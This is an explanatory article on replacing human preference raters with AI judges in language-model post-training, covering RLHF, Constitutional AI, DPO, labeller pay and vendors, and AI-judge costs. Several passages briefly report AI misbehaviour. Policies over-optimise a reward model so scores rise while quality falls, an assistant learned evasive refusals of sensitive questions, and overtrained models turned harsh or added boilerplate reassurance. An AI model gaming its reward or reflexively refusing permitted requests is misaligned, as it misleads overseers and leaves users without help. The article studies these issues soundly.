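# Replacing human raters with AI feedback: cost, speed and the risk of a self-reinforcing loop

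## How ratings train a model, and what changes when a model does the rating

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts out as a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, most of it from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). After this pretraining, the model holds a lot of information but is awkward to use. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2026) gives one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and notes on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model of the same size with further training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then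 stops.

That further training is called post-training, and much of it has relied on people's opinions. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, but a person who reads two answers can usually say which is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that these relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), companies therefore pay raters, usually contractors, to compare answers in bulk, and then train the model towards the answers that raters prefer.

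In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that the company's InstructGPT models, trained "with humans in the loop", were now the default on its paid interface for developers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, even though GPT-3 had 175 billion. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with the same methods but collected the data slightly differently.

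Some post-training no longer needs preference ratings. In mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and developers now use a growing share of their computing power to train models against such checks. They still rely on preference ratings where there is no correct answer to check against, such as for tone or how to handle a sensitive request.

### One prompt through the pipeline

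In an example from Lambert, a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. In the InstructGPT recipe, the developer first fine-tunes the pretrained model on about 10,000 examples of requests with good answers, so that it replies to such a message instead of continuing it. The resulting model is the first version of the policy, which is the name for the model being trained. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy assigns probabilities to the actions available in a situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is a whole answer.

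The policy now answers the message twice, and the answers differ because sampling is partly random. One bluntly tells the user that they'll be fine and should practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other treats the stress as normal and suggests one run-through, a choice of the main point or two, and then rest. If a rater picks the warmer answer, the choice is recorded as a preference label, which consists of the prompt, the winner and the loser. The label doesn't include the rater's reason or, usually, how strongly they preferred the winner. Meta used the strength of preference when training Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains shrank with scale. OpenAI got more comparisons from each prompt by having people rank four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

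InstructGPT's labels covered 33,000 prompts, a tiny part of what users might ask. To stretch them further, the developer fits a reward model: a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that puts out a single number for any answer. Training adjusts it until the numbers agree with the raters' choices as well as they can. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers, then

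P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Say the reward model gives the warm answer 2.0 and the blunt one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula predicts that a rater will pick the warm answer 82% of the time. Training charges the model the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the rater actually did. If the rater picked the warm answer, the charge is 0.20. If the rater picked the blunt one, it is 1.70, and the scores move a good deal further.

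The formula uses only the difference between two reward scores, so a single score means nothing by itself. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would predict the same 82% as any other pair 1.5 apart. The formula also assumes, as an approximation, that every answer has one hidden strength, which raters perceive with some noise. If 82 raters in 100 like warmth and the other 18 reliably dislike it, the fitted gap is still 1.5, and the division between the two groups is lost.

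In the last stage the policy answers a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it pushes up, averaged over many answers, is

s(answer) − β · ln( p(answer) / p₀(answer) )

where p is the probability that the policy now gives to the answer and p₀ the probability it gave before this stage began. The second term is a penalty for drifting (its average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another), and the developer sets its weight, β. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become twenty times as likely as it was loses 0.30 from its score. The reason for the penalty is that the reward model has only learned from answers like those of the early policy. Further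 afield its scores are guesses, and a strong optimiser will find the guesses that are too generous. Lambert calls the result over-optimisation: the score keeps climbing while the quality that people see goes down.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the penalised objective above and derived the policy that maximises it for a given set of scores. They then rearranged that solution to express the score in terms of the policy, as s(A) = β · ln( p(A) / p₀(A) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Computing that term would take a great deal of computation, but it is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. This leaves an ordinary classification problem. The developer trains the policy directly on the pairs, raising the probability of winners relative to losers, without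 sampling new answers. DPO uses the same preference labels as RLHF, so any flaws in them still affect the policy.

### Where the judge comes in

With AI feedback, a language model, called the judge, reads the prompt and the two answers and picks the better one. Lambert reprints a widely known instruction for this from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation. Under this instruction, the judge must compare the answers on helpfulness, accuracy, depth and a few other qualities, ignore their order and length, give a brief explanation, and then output A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. The result has the same form as a human rater's label and costs a small fraction as much, so the later training steps can run as before. When the labels are used for reinforcement learning, the method is called RLAIF, with "AI" replacing the "human" in RLHF.

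The judge and the reward model are easy to confuse, since both are usually language models and both rate answers. A judge works from instructions in plain language, and a developer can change its verdicts by editing them. A standard reward model takes no instructions. Its standard is whatever the labels contained, and changing it means new labels and a new fit. (Some newer set-ups use the judge's grades directly as the reward, often with a rubric, a list of criteria for one task.)

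The method dates from 15 December 2022, when Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* described how to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harmful outputs. Part of the motive was a problem that *Constitutional AI* describes in the company's earlier work, where crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to sensitive questions and the assistant learned to say that it couldn't answer. Fixing this problem the usual way meant giving raters new instructions and collecting new labels. The researchers wanted to write the standard once, as a short list of principles they called a constitution, and have a model apply it.

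They also noted that RLHF had already moved partly in this direction, because a model provides the reward during training, not a person watching. That is fair, but in RLHF the reward model's standard comes from tens of thousands of human choices, whereas a constitution is a page or two of text.

### Constitutional AI, stage by stage

Anthropic started with an assistant it had trained by RLHF on human helpfulness labels alone, so the assistant would also help with harmful requests. In the first stage, the researchers gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. For each answer, they drew a principle at random from a set of sixteen and asked the same assistant to criticise the answer using that principle, then rewrite it. They did this four times per prompt, with another principle each time, which produced about 730,000 revisions from 182,831 prompts. They then fine-tuned a pretrained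 model on these revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

*Constitutional AI* reports that many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the first rewrite usually still removed most of the harm. With large models, skipping the critique and only rewriting worked about as well. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

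The second stage is what people now call AI feedback. The model from the first stage wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge, here usually a plain pretrained model, then received a multiple-choice question containing the prompt, the answers marked (A) and (B), and one principle. The researchers used the probabilities it gave to (A) and (B) as the label. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 70 to 30 trains the reward model toward a score gap of about 0.85, while a flat "A wins" would keep widening the gap. These soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones.

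In one variant, the judge reasoned in writing before it chose. This made its confidence unreliable, because a judge that has just argued for (A) gives (A) a probability close to 100%. In these original experiments, the best results came from forcing every such label into the range from 40% to 60%, which caps the gap at about 0.4. Without the cap, the trained model gave more extreme responses.

The rest of the procedure was ordinary RLHF, with one reward model trained on both AI and human comparisons. The AI judge made 182,831 of them, all on harmlessness, and people made 135,296, all on helpfulness. This first replacement of human raters was therefore partial, with about 43% of the labels still coming from people. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant more harmless than its RLHF counterparts. The researchers expected that AI feedback could also replace human labels for helpfulness, but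 left that for later.

### The human work that remains

| Step | RLHF | Constitutional AI, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Write the prompts | People | People wrote 42,496, a model 140,335 |
| Set the standard | Instructions to raters | Written principles and worked examples |
| Write the two answers | Policy | Policy |
| Pick the better answer | Rater | Judge |
| Fit the reward model | Software | Software |
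| Train the policy | Software | Software |
| Test the result | Raters | Raters |

Only the fourth row has to change. People have to write at least the first prompts, because a judge can compare answers only to questions that a person, or a model working from human examples, has written. In *Constitutional AI*, the human prompts came from crowdworkers who had spent whole conversations trying to get a model to say something harmful.

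Writing the principles takes far less labour than labelling did, but each principle matters far more than a single label, because 16 principles spread over 182,831 comparisons governed about 11,400 labels each. A careless principle distorts thousands of labels in the same way, whereas a careless rater spoils only their own, and colleagues' labels dilute the damage. The researchers acknowledged that they had chosen their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redo the selection before anybody relied on it.

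People also still did the checking, with crowdworkers making more than 18,000 comparisons to test the models against each other. The researchers found that a policy trained for too long became harsh, or added boilerplate reassurance to its answers to most hostile prompts. The reward score was a poor guide to these faults, because training had pushed the policy towards what scored well. The researchers reworded some of the principles to discourage overreaction, and behaviour seemed to improve. They warn that a method which needs less human feedback also makes it easier to release systems that people have not thoroughly tested and observed.

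Nearly four years later, Lambert describes RLAIF as a default method in post-training, but says that human data has not been completely replaced and that companies still treat it as a major advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels are biased with little noise. Noise largely averages out over thousands of comparisons, but the reward model learns the bias.

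### The loop

In Anthropic's experiment, the chain of models began with people's labels, which trained the helpful assistant. That assistant wrote the revisions and, in the variant with written reasoning, also served as the judge for its successor. The experiment stopped there, but *Constitutional AI* describes how the process could continue. As a policy changes during training, its answers drift away from those the reward model learned from, so it helps to label new answers and refit the reward model. The paper notes that with AI feedback, a developer could automate this entirely.

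A developer can keep the same judge through such repetition but has a good reason to replace it. More capable models proved better at recognising harmful answers, and a company's most capable model is often the one it has just finished training. So the newest policy takes over as judge. A generation is one full cycle in which a model is trained and then helps produce the training data for the next model.

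In the loop, a judge labels pairs of answers, and the labels train a successor, either through a reward model or through DPO. The successor then becomes the judge, and its labels train the next model. Under RLHF, each round of labelling adds new choices by people, but this loop includes them only where the developer has arranged for them. If the first judge favoured the warm answer to the nervous speaker a little too much, its labels contain that bias, and the successor may well bring the same bias to the next round of comparisons.

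## What a pool of human raters costs in money and time

An AI judge replaces human raters in one task, choosing the better of two answers, so the savings depend on what people charge for that task. Lambert puts a single human preference label at about $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a leading model produces one for less than a cent. The human price varies widely with the rater's hourly pay, the minutes a comparison takes, the vendor's share and the number of people who judge each pair.

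### Hourly pay

Scale AI, one of the largest sellers of human-labelled data, runs a platform called Outlier. Julián Posada, a researcher at Yale, found that Outlier advertised up to $180 an hour to doctors in the United States, up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). General work in the United States falls in between. In April, the newsletter Breaking Even This Week (2026) put pay on the DataAnnotation platform at $20 to $50 an hour for generalists and $50 to more than $100 for specialists.

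Recruiters offer some experts much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which draws on Bloomberg reporting, lists offers of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

Most of these are advertised rates, often given as "up to" a figure, and actual earnings can be a good deal lower. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, who reported a median of $15 an hour. Advertised rates for expert work also vary so widely that you can't tell much about what a developer paid from its claim to use "expert raters". On 4 December 2026, the median advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, according to AITraining.jobs'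 *The AI Training Rate Card*.

### The vendor's share

Most of this money passes through a vendor, which recruits the raters, runs the software and charges the AI company. One such vendor is Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor took in $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

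茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, summarises the same report and adds that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor still has to pay for recruiters, engineers and offices out of that margin before it makes any profit.

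Contractors get two thirds of the $614 million, or about $410 million, which leaves roughly $205 million for Mercor. The contractors' share and the margin add up to almost exactly the whole, so contractor pay must account for nearly all of the direct costs. On a $1 label, the rater would get about 67 cents, which means Mercor adds about 50% to what it pays. Mercor expects its margin to reach 46% next year and 56% in 2030, as it grows and its mix of business changes.

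Adding 50% to hourly pay also gives a rough client price for other kinds of rater, though other vendors may take a larger or smaller share than Mercor. The table below assumes that a rater spends three minutes on each comparison and completes 20 an hour.

| Rater | Pay per hour | Client price per hour | Client price per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog speaker in the Philippines, Outlier | up to $7.50 | up to $11 | up to $0.56 |
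| Median US data worker in the union survey | $15 | $23 | $1.13 |
| Generalist, DataAnnotation | $20–50 | $30–75 | $1.50–3.75 |
| Specialist, DataAnnotation | $50–100 | $75–150 | $3.75–7.50 |
| US doctor, Outlier | up to $180 | up to $270 | up to $13.50 |
| US civil rights attorney | up to $400 | up to $600 | up to $30 |

Lambert's $1 fits an ordinary American rater who works quickly. His $10 could be an expert's price, or an ordinary rater's price for a slow task. Clubic's *Des travailleurs de l'ombre portent plainte pour violation des règles* covers complaints that the privacy group noyb brought against Scale AI in October 2026 on behalf of five Outlier workers. Their tasks included writing prompts and ranking answers. They had 20 minutes for each task, at $20 an hour, and Outlier halved the rate if they ran over. A 20-minute task pays $6.67, and with 50% on top it costs the client $10.

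Investors expect companies to keep paying for human expertise. On 10 November 2026, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, announced that Mercor, which he co-founded and runs, had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. CNA (2026) puts the valuation a year earlier at about $10 billion. The Information reports gross revenue of $10 million two years before, and Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that by the end of October 2026 Mercor was taking in money at a rate of $3 billion a year.

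None of this proves that demand for preference labels is growing, because Mercor's revenue could multiply even if the number of people comparing chatbot answers stayed flat. Mercor also sells evaluations, and this year it bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds simulated business software for training AI agents.

### A budget for 100,000 comparisons

Anthropic used 135,296 human comparisons in its first experiment with AI feedback, so 100,000 is a realistic number to buy. The table shows what they would cost at both ends of Lambert's range, assuming his figures are the price of one person's judgement. The calendar times assume 40-hour weeks.

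| 100,000 comparisons | One rater each | Three raters each |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at $1 per label | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost at $10 per label | $1 million | $3 million |
| Labour at 20 an hour | 5,000 hours | 15,000 hours |
| Time for 50 raters | 2.5 weeks | 7.5 weeks |
| Time for 1,000 raters | 5 hours | 15 hours, or about 2 days |

The rating speed is the weakest assumption in this estimate. At the 20 minutes that Outlier allows for its more complex tasks, a rater completes three an hour, and a single pass over the data takes 33,333 hours. Fifty raters would need almost 17 weeks, and 1,000 raters would need most of one week. Full-time hours are also optimistic, since the median worker in the union survey had 29 paid hours a week. Working 29 hours a week, 50 raters would need about three and a half weeks even at the faster speed.

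The table always favors the larger pool, and finding the people shouldn't be hard. Outlier claims more than 900,000 freelancers, according to Mediafax's *Compania Scale AI este acuzată de colectarea ilegală a datelor*, and Foody counts more than five million experts in Mercor's network. But each new rater has to learn the instructions before producing anything useful. In *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, gadallon describes a freelancer who received $300 for a trial task that involved grading model answers against rubrics. Giving every rater such a trial would cost $15,000 for 50 raters and $300,000 for 1,000. The $300,000 is three times the whole budget at $1 a label, and it would buy five hours of work from each person. A pool of that size makes sense only if the raters stay for further projects.

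Vendors also have to find people who are good enough. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet, a Turkish news site, which would mean screening 50 to 100 people for each one accepted. Applicants to these platforms have a video interview with an AI avatar, which presumably keeps the cost of each rejection low. It also means that AI helps select the human raters.

### Disagreement between raters

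A project might pay three people to judge the same comparison because people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even though OpenAI had screened them first. If two people chose between two answers at random, they would agree 50% of the time.

Suppose one of the two answers really is better, and each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

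P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.73 gives a p of about 0.84. The majority of three raters is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which comes to about 0.93. Paying for two more raters on every pair therefore cuts the share of wrong labels from about 16% to 7%.

The client can get the same improvement for less by calling in the third rater only when the first two disagree, because a third vote can't change the majority when they agree. With 73% agreement, each comparison needs 2.27 labels on average. At $1 a label, the 100,000 comparisons cost $227,000, which is $73,000 less than using three raters every time.

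Taking a majority vote among raters assumes that their disagreement is error. Lambert shows a pair of ChatGPT answers so similar in content that almost any choice between them would be arbitrary. A third vote adds little in such cases. Raters may also want different things from an answer, in which case a majority vote discards the minority's view. Lambert lists as an open question whether developers should treat disagreement as noise or as a signal.

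The extra money could instead pay for ratings of different pairs. That is probably the better use for training data, because random errors tend to average out over many comparisons and new prompts expose the reward model to more situations. Repeated ratings are easier to justify for the smaller set of human labels that a developer uses to test a judge, where a wrong label can make a correct verdict count as an error.

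### From instructions to usable labels

A thousand raters could make the comparisons in a day, but the developer would wait much longer for usable data. In Lambert's account, it first has to find a vendor, and vendors are short of labour and favour big customers. The two sides then agree on instructions, a long document that covers priorities and awkward cases. Raters in high-demand areas such as mathematics and coding have to be booked weeks ahead.

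Vendors deliver labels in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a typical contract. Lambert's example contract, worth roughly $500,000, is a small one. The first weeks are for calibration, as the client finds out what its instructions left unclear. It can expect to throw away more of the data from these batches than from later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the client hopes to see the new labels improve the model. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

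The wait matters because preference labels become less useful as the model changes. If the developers improve the model during those six weeks, they receive comparisons between answers it would no longer write. They can't easily postpone the order, because vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead. Lambert thinks it likely that AI companies have "wasted" millions of dollars on datasets they never used in their final models.

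At the cheap rate of $1 a label, using two raters per comparison and adding a third only when they disagree costs an average of $2.27. If a more senior person then reviews one comparison in ten, at $10 each, the average rises to $3.27. If the team discards a quarter of the results, each usable comparison costs $4.36. The shares for review and discarding are guesses, and a practised team might do better. On these guesses, checking and discarding work raises the cost of the $100,000 order to $436,000, excluding the salaries of the client's own staff who write the instructions and inspect the batches.

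### What raters' working conditions do to the labels

Vendors also make raters bear some of the cost. Two thirds of workers in the union survey spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for it. For a worker with median pay and hours, three unpaid hours a week lower the real wage from $15 to about $13.60 an hour. Paying for those hours would add about 10% to the wage bill. The sample is small and a union helped gather it, so the figures may not represent the whole workforce.

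In the same survey, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks without adequate training. Bianet interviewed a contractor on a project for a leading AI lab where the client sharply cut the time per task and the platform withheld pay for work that ran over. The number of workers tripled at the same time, and her work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks. On those terms, a quick guess pays better than a careful reading, and the client can't tell from a single label which one it got.

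Raters can also save time by asking a chatbot. *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a Mercor spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that some contractors had been using AI to rate AI outputs. She didn't say how many, and no reliable estimate seems to exist. The client then pays human prices for AI labels and, more seriously, loses an independent check. Suppose that people agree with a company's AI judge on 70% of comparisons, but a tenth of the "human" labels secretly come from a model that always agrees with the judge. The company will measure 73% agreement and overestimate how well its judge matches people.

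Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, which is meant to catch people cutting corners. Plaintiffs in the Texas case *White v. Mercor* allege that the company watched contractors' screens and deducted hours before paying them. A security breach in the spring then exposed recorded interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers, according to Bianet. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it as of July, according to 茄子.

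The usual method of training a model to refuse cruel or dangerous requests requires people to read cruel and dangerous answers, which is unpleasant whatever the pay. Only 23% of the surveyed workers had health insurance from their employer. Bianet lists psychological harm from disturbing material among the claims behind a $12.5 million settlement that Scale AI and others agreed to this year. Infobae's more detailed account mentions only unpaid wages and expenses, so the settlement is a poor guide to what such harm costs. An AI judge spares people much of this reading, a benefit that isn't reflected in the price per label.

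### Cancelled projects and employment disputes

A client can also lose a trained pool suddenly. Mercor's Musen project for Meta employed about 5,000 raters at its peak, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*, and contractors had expected it to run into 2026. Its end was announced on 11 November 2025, with "project scope changes" given as the reason, according to Ngo (2025) in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Mercor soon offered the raters a very similar project at $16 an hour instead of $21, a 24% pay cut. A client that saves money this way may lose the people who had already learned its instructions.

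In April 2026, the outsourcing firm Sama laid off more than 1,000 workers in Nairobi after Meta ended its engagement there. For *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) spoke to one of them, who had worked at Sama for over a decade and earned about $230 a month before tax. Her case also shows why it is hard to say who is responsible for raters, since Meta called Sama the employer and Sama pointed to its compliance with Kenyan law.

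In the United States, the dispute is over whether raters are employees. Vendors treat most of them as independent contractors, and the California and Texas suits challenge this. Scale AI and its co-defendants deny breaking the law, and by 17 November the judge had not given final approval to the $12.5 million settlement. The Department of Labor separately investigated whether Scale AI complied with the federal law on minimum wages and overtime. It closed that investigation in May 2025, according to Reuters' *US Department of Labor closes investigation into Scale AI* (2025).

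The disputes have added little to the price of labels so far. The settlement equals 1.4% of Scale AI's 2024 revenue of about $870 million. A ruling that raters are employees would matter more, because vendors might owe overtime and pay for waiting time on every future project.

### Labels against computing power

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that in 2024 the AI industry spent about 3.1 times as much on data labelling as on the computing power for its leading models. They compared the total revenues of labelling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox with the total reported computing costs of models that included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

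Vendor revenue is only a rough measure of what AI developers spend on labels. It can overstate that spending because it includes sales to other customers. Contrary Research notes that Scale AI's customers have included Toyota, Lyft and General Motors, which were not buying comparisons to train chatbots like GPT-4o. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reports a Pentagon contract for sifting data and helping with decisions. That deal came after 2024, but it illustrates how much of a vendor's income can come from work unrelated to chatbots. Counting only a few large vendors can also understate spending, because it misses smaller firms and developers' own staff. Arends cites research that found almost 500 companies in data collection and labelling.

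The 3.1 ratio compares vendors' revenue from all labels, including those developers bought and never used, with the computing cost of only the final training run of each released model. Zhu and Kang state that they exclude earlier experiments and the cost of building data centres. Counting failed runs would lower the ratio, possibly by a lot.

Zhu and Kang's growth figure is harder to believe. They report that labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs rose only 1.3-fold. If total spending had risen that much, Scale AI's $870 million alone would correspond to about $10 million a year earlier, far too little for a year when much of the industry was trying to catch up with ChatGPT. They attribute the figure largely to Mercor, then a tiny company growing very fast, and don't expect such growth to continue. The figure may be an average of the companies' growth rates,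 which would be a poor measure of growth in total spending.

Zhu and Kang also estimate data costs for two models whose developers published how much data and computing power they used. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, needed about $500,000 of computing power and 140,000 training examples. At an assumed $100 per example, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing power. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, needed $360 of computing power and 600 examples, which would have cost $60,000 at the same rate, or 167 times as much. They point out that the data would still cost more than the computing power if their estimates were ten times too high.

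For MiniMax-M1, the data would cost as much as the computing power at $3.57 per example, which is within Lambert's range for a preference label. At $1, the data would cost less than a third as much as the computing power. The $100 figure may be fair for what these models actually trained on, since an expert can spend hours writing a hard problem with a checkable answer, but a rater choosing between two finished answers does much less work.

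## What AI feedback costs and how fast it is

A developer who rents a judge from a provider pays by the token. Providers charge one price for input, the text the developer sends, and a higher price for output, the text the model writes. A label therefore costs

calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

where "calls" is the number of times the developer queries the judge for each label. Two is common, since judges tend to favour an answer for its position, and a second call with the order swapped offsets that.

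### Two published comparisons

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated that choosing the better of two summaries of a Reddit post costs $0.06 with an AI judge and $0.67 with a human rater. Their prompt, which included the instructions, the post and both summaries, averaged 830 tokens, and the judge wrote 61 tokens of reasoning. At the September 2023 GPT-4 prices they used, $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, one call costs 2.9 cents and two cost 5.7 cents, so the $0.06 covers two calls, one for each order of the summaries.

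Nobody paid that price, because the judge in the experiments was Google's own PaLM 2. The estimate is also a little low. The judge first wrote its reasoning, then a second request sent it the whole prompt again, with the reasoning attached, to get the verdict. The researchers counted the prompt only once for each order. A provider that billed both requests in full would have charged about $0.11.

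The human price of $0.67 per label comes from applying the rate of Google Cloud's labelling service, about $0.11 per 50 words, to the 304 words of an average post and its two summaries. This price excludes the cost of training raters and is a third below the $1 that Lambert gives as the low end for 2026. On these figures, human labels cost between six and twelve times as much as AI labels in 2023.

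Li, Xiao and colleagues at Tencent (2024) found a far larger gap in *HRLAIF*. They needed comparisons among nine answers to each prompt, which makes 36 pairs. GPT-3.5 judged them for ¥0.32 per prompt, or ¥0.35 with a more careful procedure for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Human labels cost ¥6.3 per pair, with three people judging each pair, and the researchers put the total at "approximately ¥150" per prompt. But 36 pairs at ¥6.3 come to ¥227, and they don't explain the difference. Human labels cost about 470 times as much as the basic AI labels if the total is ¥150, and about 710 times as much if it is ¥227.

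Part of this gap comes from paying three people for each pair, and much of the rest comes from the choice of judge. OpenAI's *Pricing* still listed both models in September 2026, with GPT-4's input price at 60 times GPT-3.5's.

### The same label at current prices

In November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. OpenAI's *Flagship models* gives the same prices for GPT-6.2 Sol. The Reddit label now costs

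2 × (830 × $2 + 61 × $10) / 1,000,000 = $0.0045

which is less than a twelfth of the 2023 estimate. A set of 100,000 such labels costs $454, compared with $100,000 for one human rater per pair at $1 each.

The price also depends on the size of the judge and on how much it reads and writes. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, both small models, cost $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens, while Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 and $40. The table applies these prices to the Reddit label, to a judge that reasons at length before deciding, and to a judge that compares records of an AI agent's work. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as repairing a program.)

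| Tokens per call, two calls per label | Judge at $0.10 / $0.50 | Judge at $2 / $10 | Judge at $8 / $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 830 in, 61 out | $0.0002 | $0.0045 | $0.018 |
| 830 in, 1,000 out | $0.0012 | $0.023 | $0.093 |
| 50,000 in, 2,000 out | $0.012 | $0.24 | $0.96 |

Reasoning is expensive because output costs five times as much as input. Output makes up 27% of the bill in the first row and 86% in the second. OpenAI warns its business customers that a higher reasoning setting can increase the number of tokens, though the price per token stays the same. Even so, the judge in the middle column would have to write about 50,000 tokens per call before the Reddit label cost $1. The most expensive judge would reach $1 at about 12,300 tokens per call, which is a lot of reasoning for a Reddit summary but not for a hard math problem.

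With the agent records, the saving depends on how much a human rater would need to read. At the usual rule of thumb of three quarters of a word per token, 50,000 tokens are about 37,500 words. Reading them at 250 words a minute takes two and a half hours, which costs the client about $57 at the $23 an hour estimated earlier for a median American data worker. The middle judge costs about 1/240 as much. But a rater may not need to read the record at all. If two agents have each built a web page, the rater can open both and choose one in three minutes, for about $1.13. If the AI judge still has to process the whole record, the middle judge saves less than 80% of the human price, and the most expensive judge saves almost nothing.

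Anthropic charges five times as much per token for Haiku 5.5 once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, so trimming a record from just over that length to just under it cuts the input cost from about 5 cents to 1 cent per call.

Long instructions needn't cost much, because providers discount text they have recently processed for the same customer. Suppose the judge applies a 5,000-token rubric in each of 200,000 calls. The rubric adds $2,000 at the full rate of $2 per million tokens, but only about $100 at the $0.10 rate that Anthropic and OpenAI both offer for stored text on their $2 models.

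These prices go out of date quickly. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, records that the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna fell from $1.00 to $0.20 on 30 July 2026, and its output price from $6.00 to $1.20. By the end of October, GPT-6 Luna cost less than half of those reduced prices. The cost of the Reddit label fell from about $0.0024 to $0.0002 in three months. A company that runs its own judge doesn't pay list prices, but it has to supply the chips.

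### Labels in minutes

At three minutes per comparison, a thousand people need five hours to judge 100,000 pairs. An AI judge's speed depends largely on how many calls the provider will run at once. In May 2026, DeepSeek allowed 2,500 simultaneous calls to its cheaper model, V4-Flash, and 500 to V4-Pro. If a short verdict takes five seconds, the 200,000 calls for 100,000 labels take about seven minutes at the higher limit and 33 minutes at the lower one. If the judge reasons for 30 seconds each time, the same calls take 40 minutes at the higher limit and a little over three hours at the lower one. Not every customer gets such limits; Anthropic, for example, sets them by usage tier.

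Developers pay less if they can wait for results. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all halve the price of jobs submitted in bulk, which OpenAI may take up to 24 hours to complete. At that price, the 100,000 labels cost $227. OpenAI has also introduced shorter waits for some models, with 30% off for completion within two hours and 40% off within eight.

The speed of AI feedback is most useful after the first round of labeling. A developer who reads a few hundred labels often finds that the instructions were unclear, for instance about whether a longer summary should win. Correcting them with human raters means retraining people and waiting for new batches, whereas a developer using an AI judge can edit the prompt and label all 100,000 pairs again for another $454. Ten rounds cost about $4,500, and a trial on 2,000 pairs costs $9. Li and colleagues consider this the main advantage of AI feedback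 while a team is still changing its methods from week to week.

### Scoring answers during training

A developer labels a fixed set of pairs once, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer that the policy writes along the way. Take a run of 1,000 steps in which the policy answers 512 prompts per step, 16 times each:

1,000 × 512 × 16 = 8,192,000 scores

If people supplied the scores at $1 and three minutes each, the work would cost $8.2 million and take 409,600 hours, or more than ten weeks for 1,000 full-time raters. Training can't move to the next step until it has all 8,192 scores for the current one, so the computers would stand idle for about 25 minutes per step, as well as every night and weekend. RLHF needs a reward model to avoid this expense and delay.

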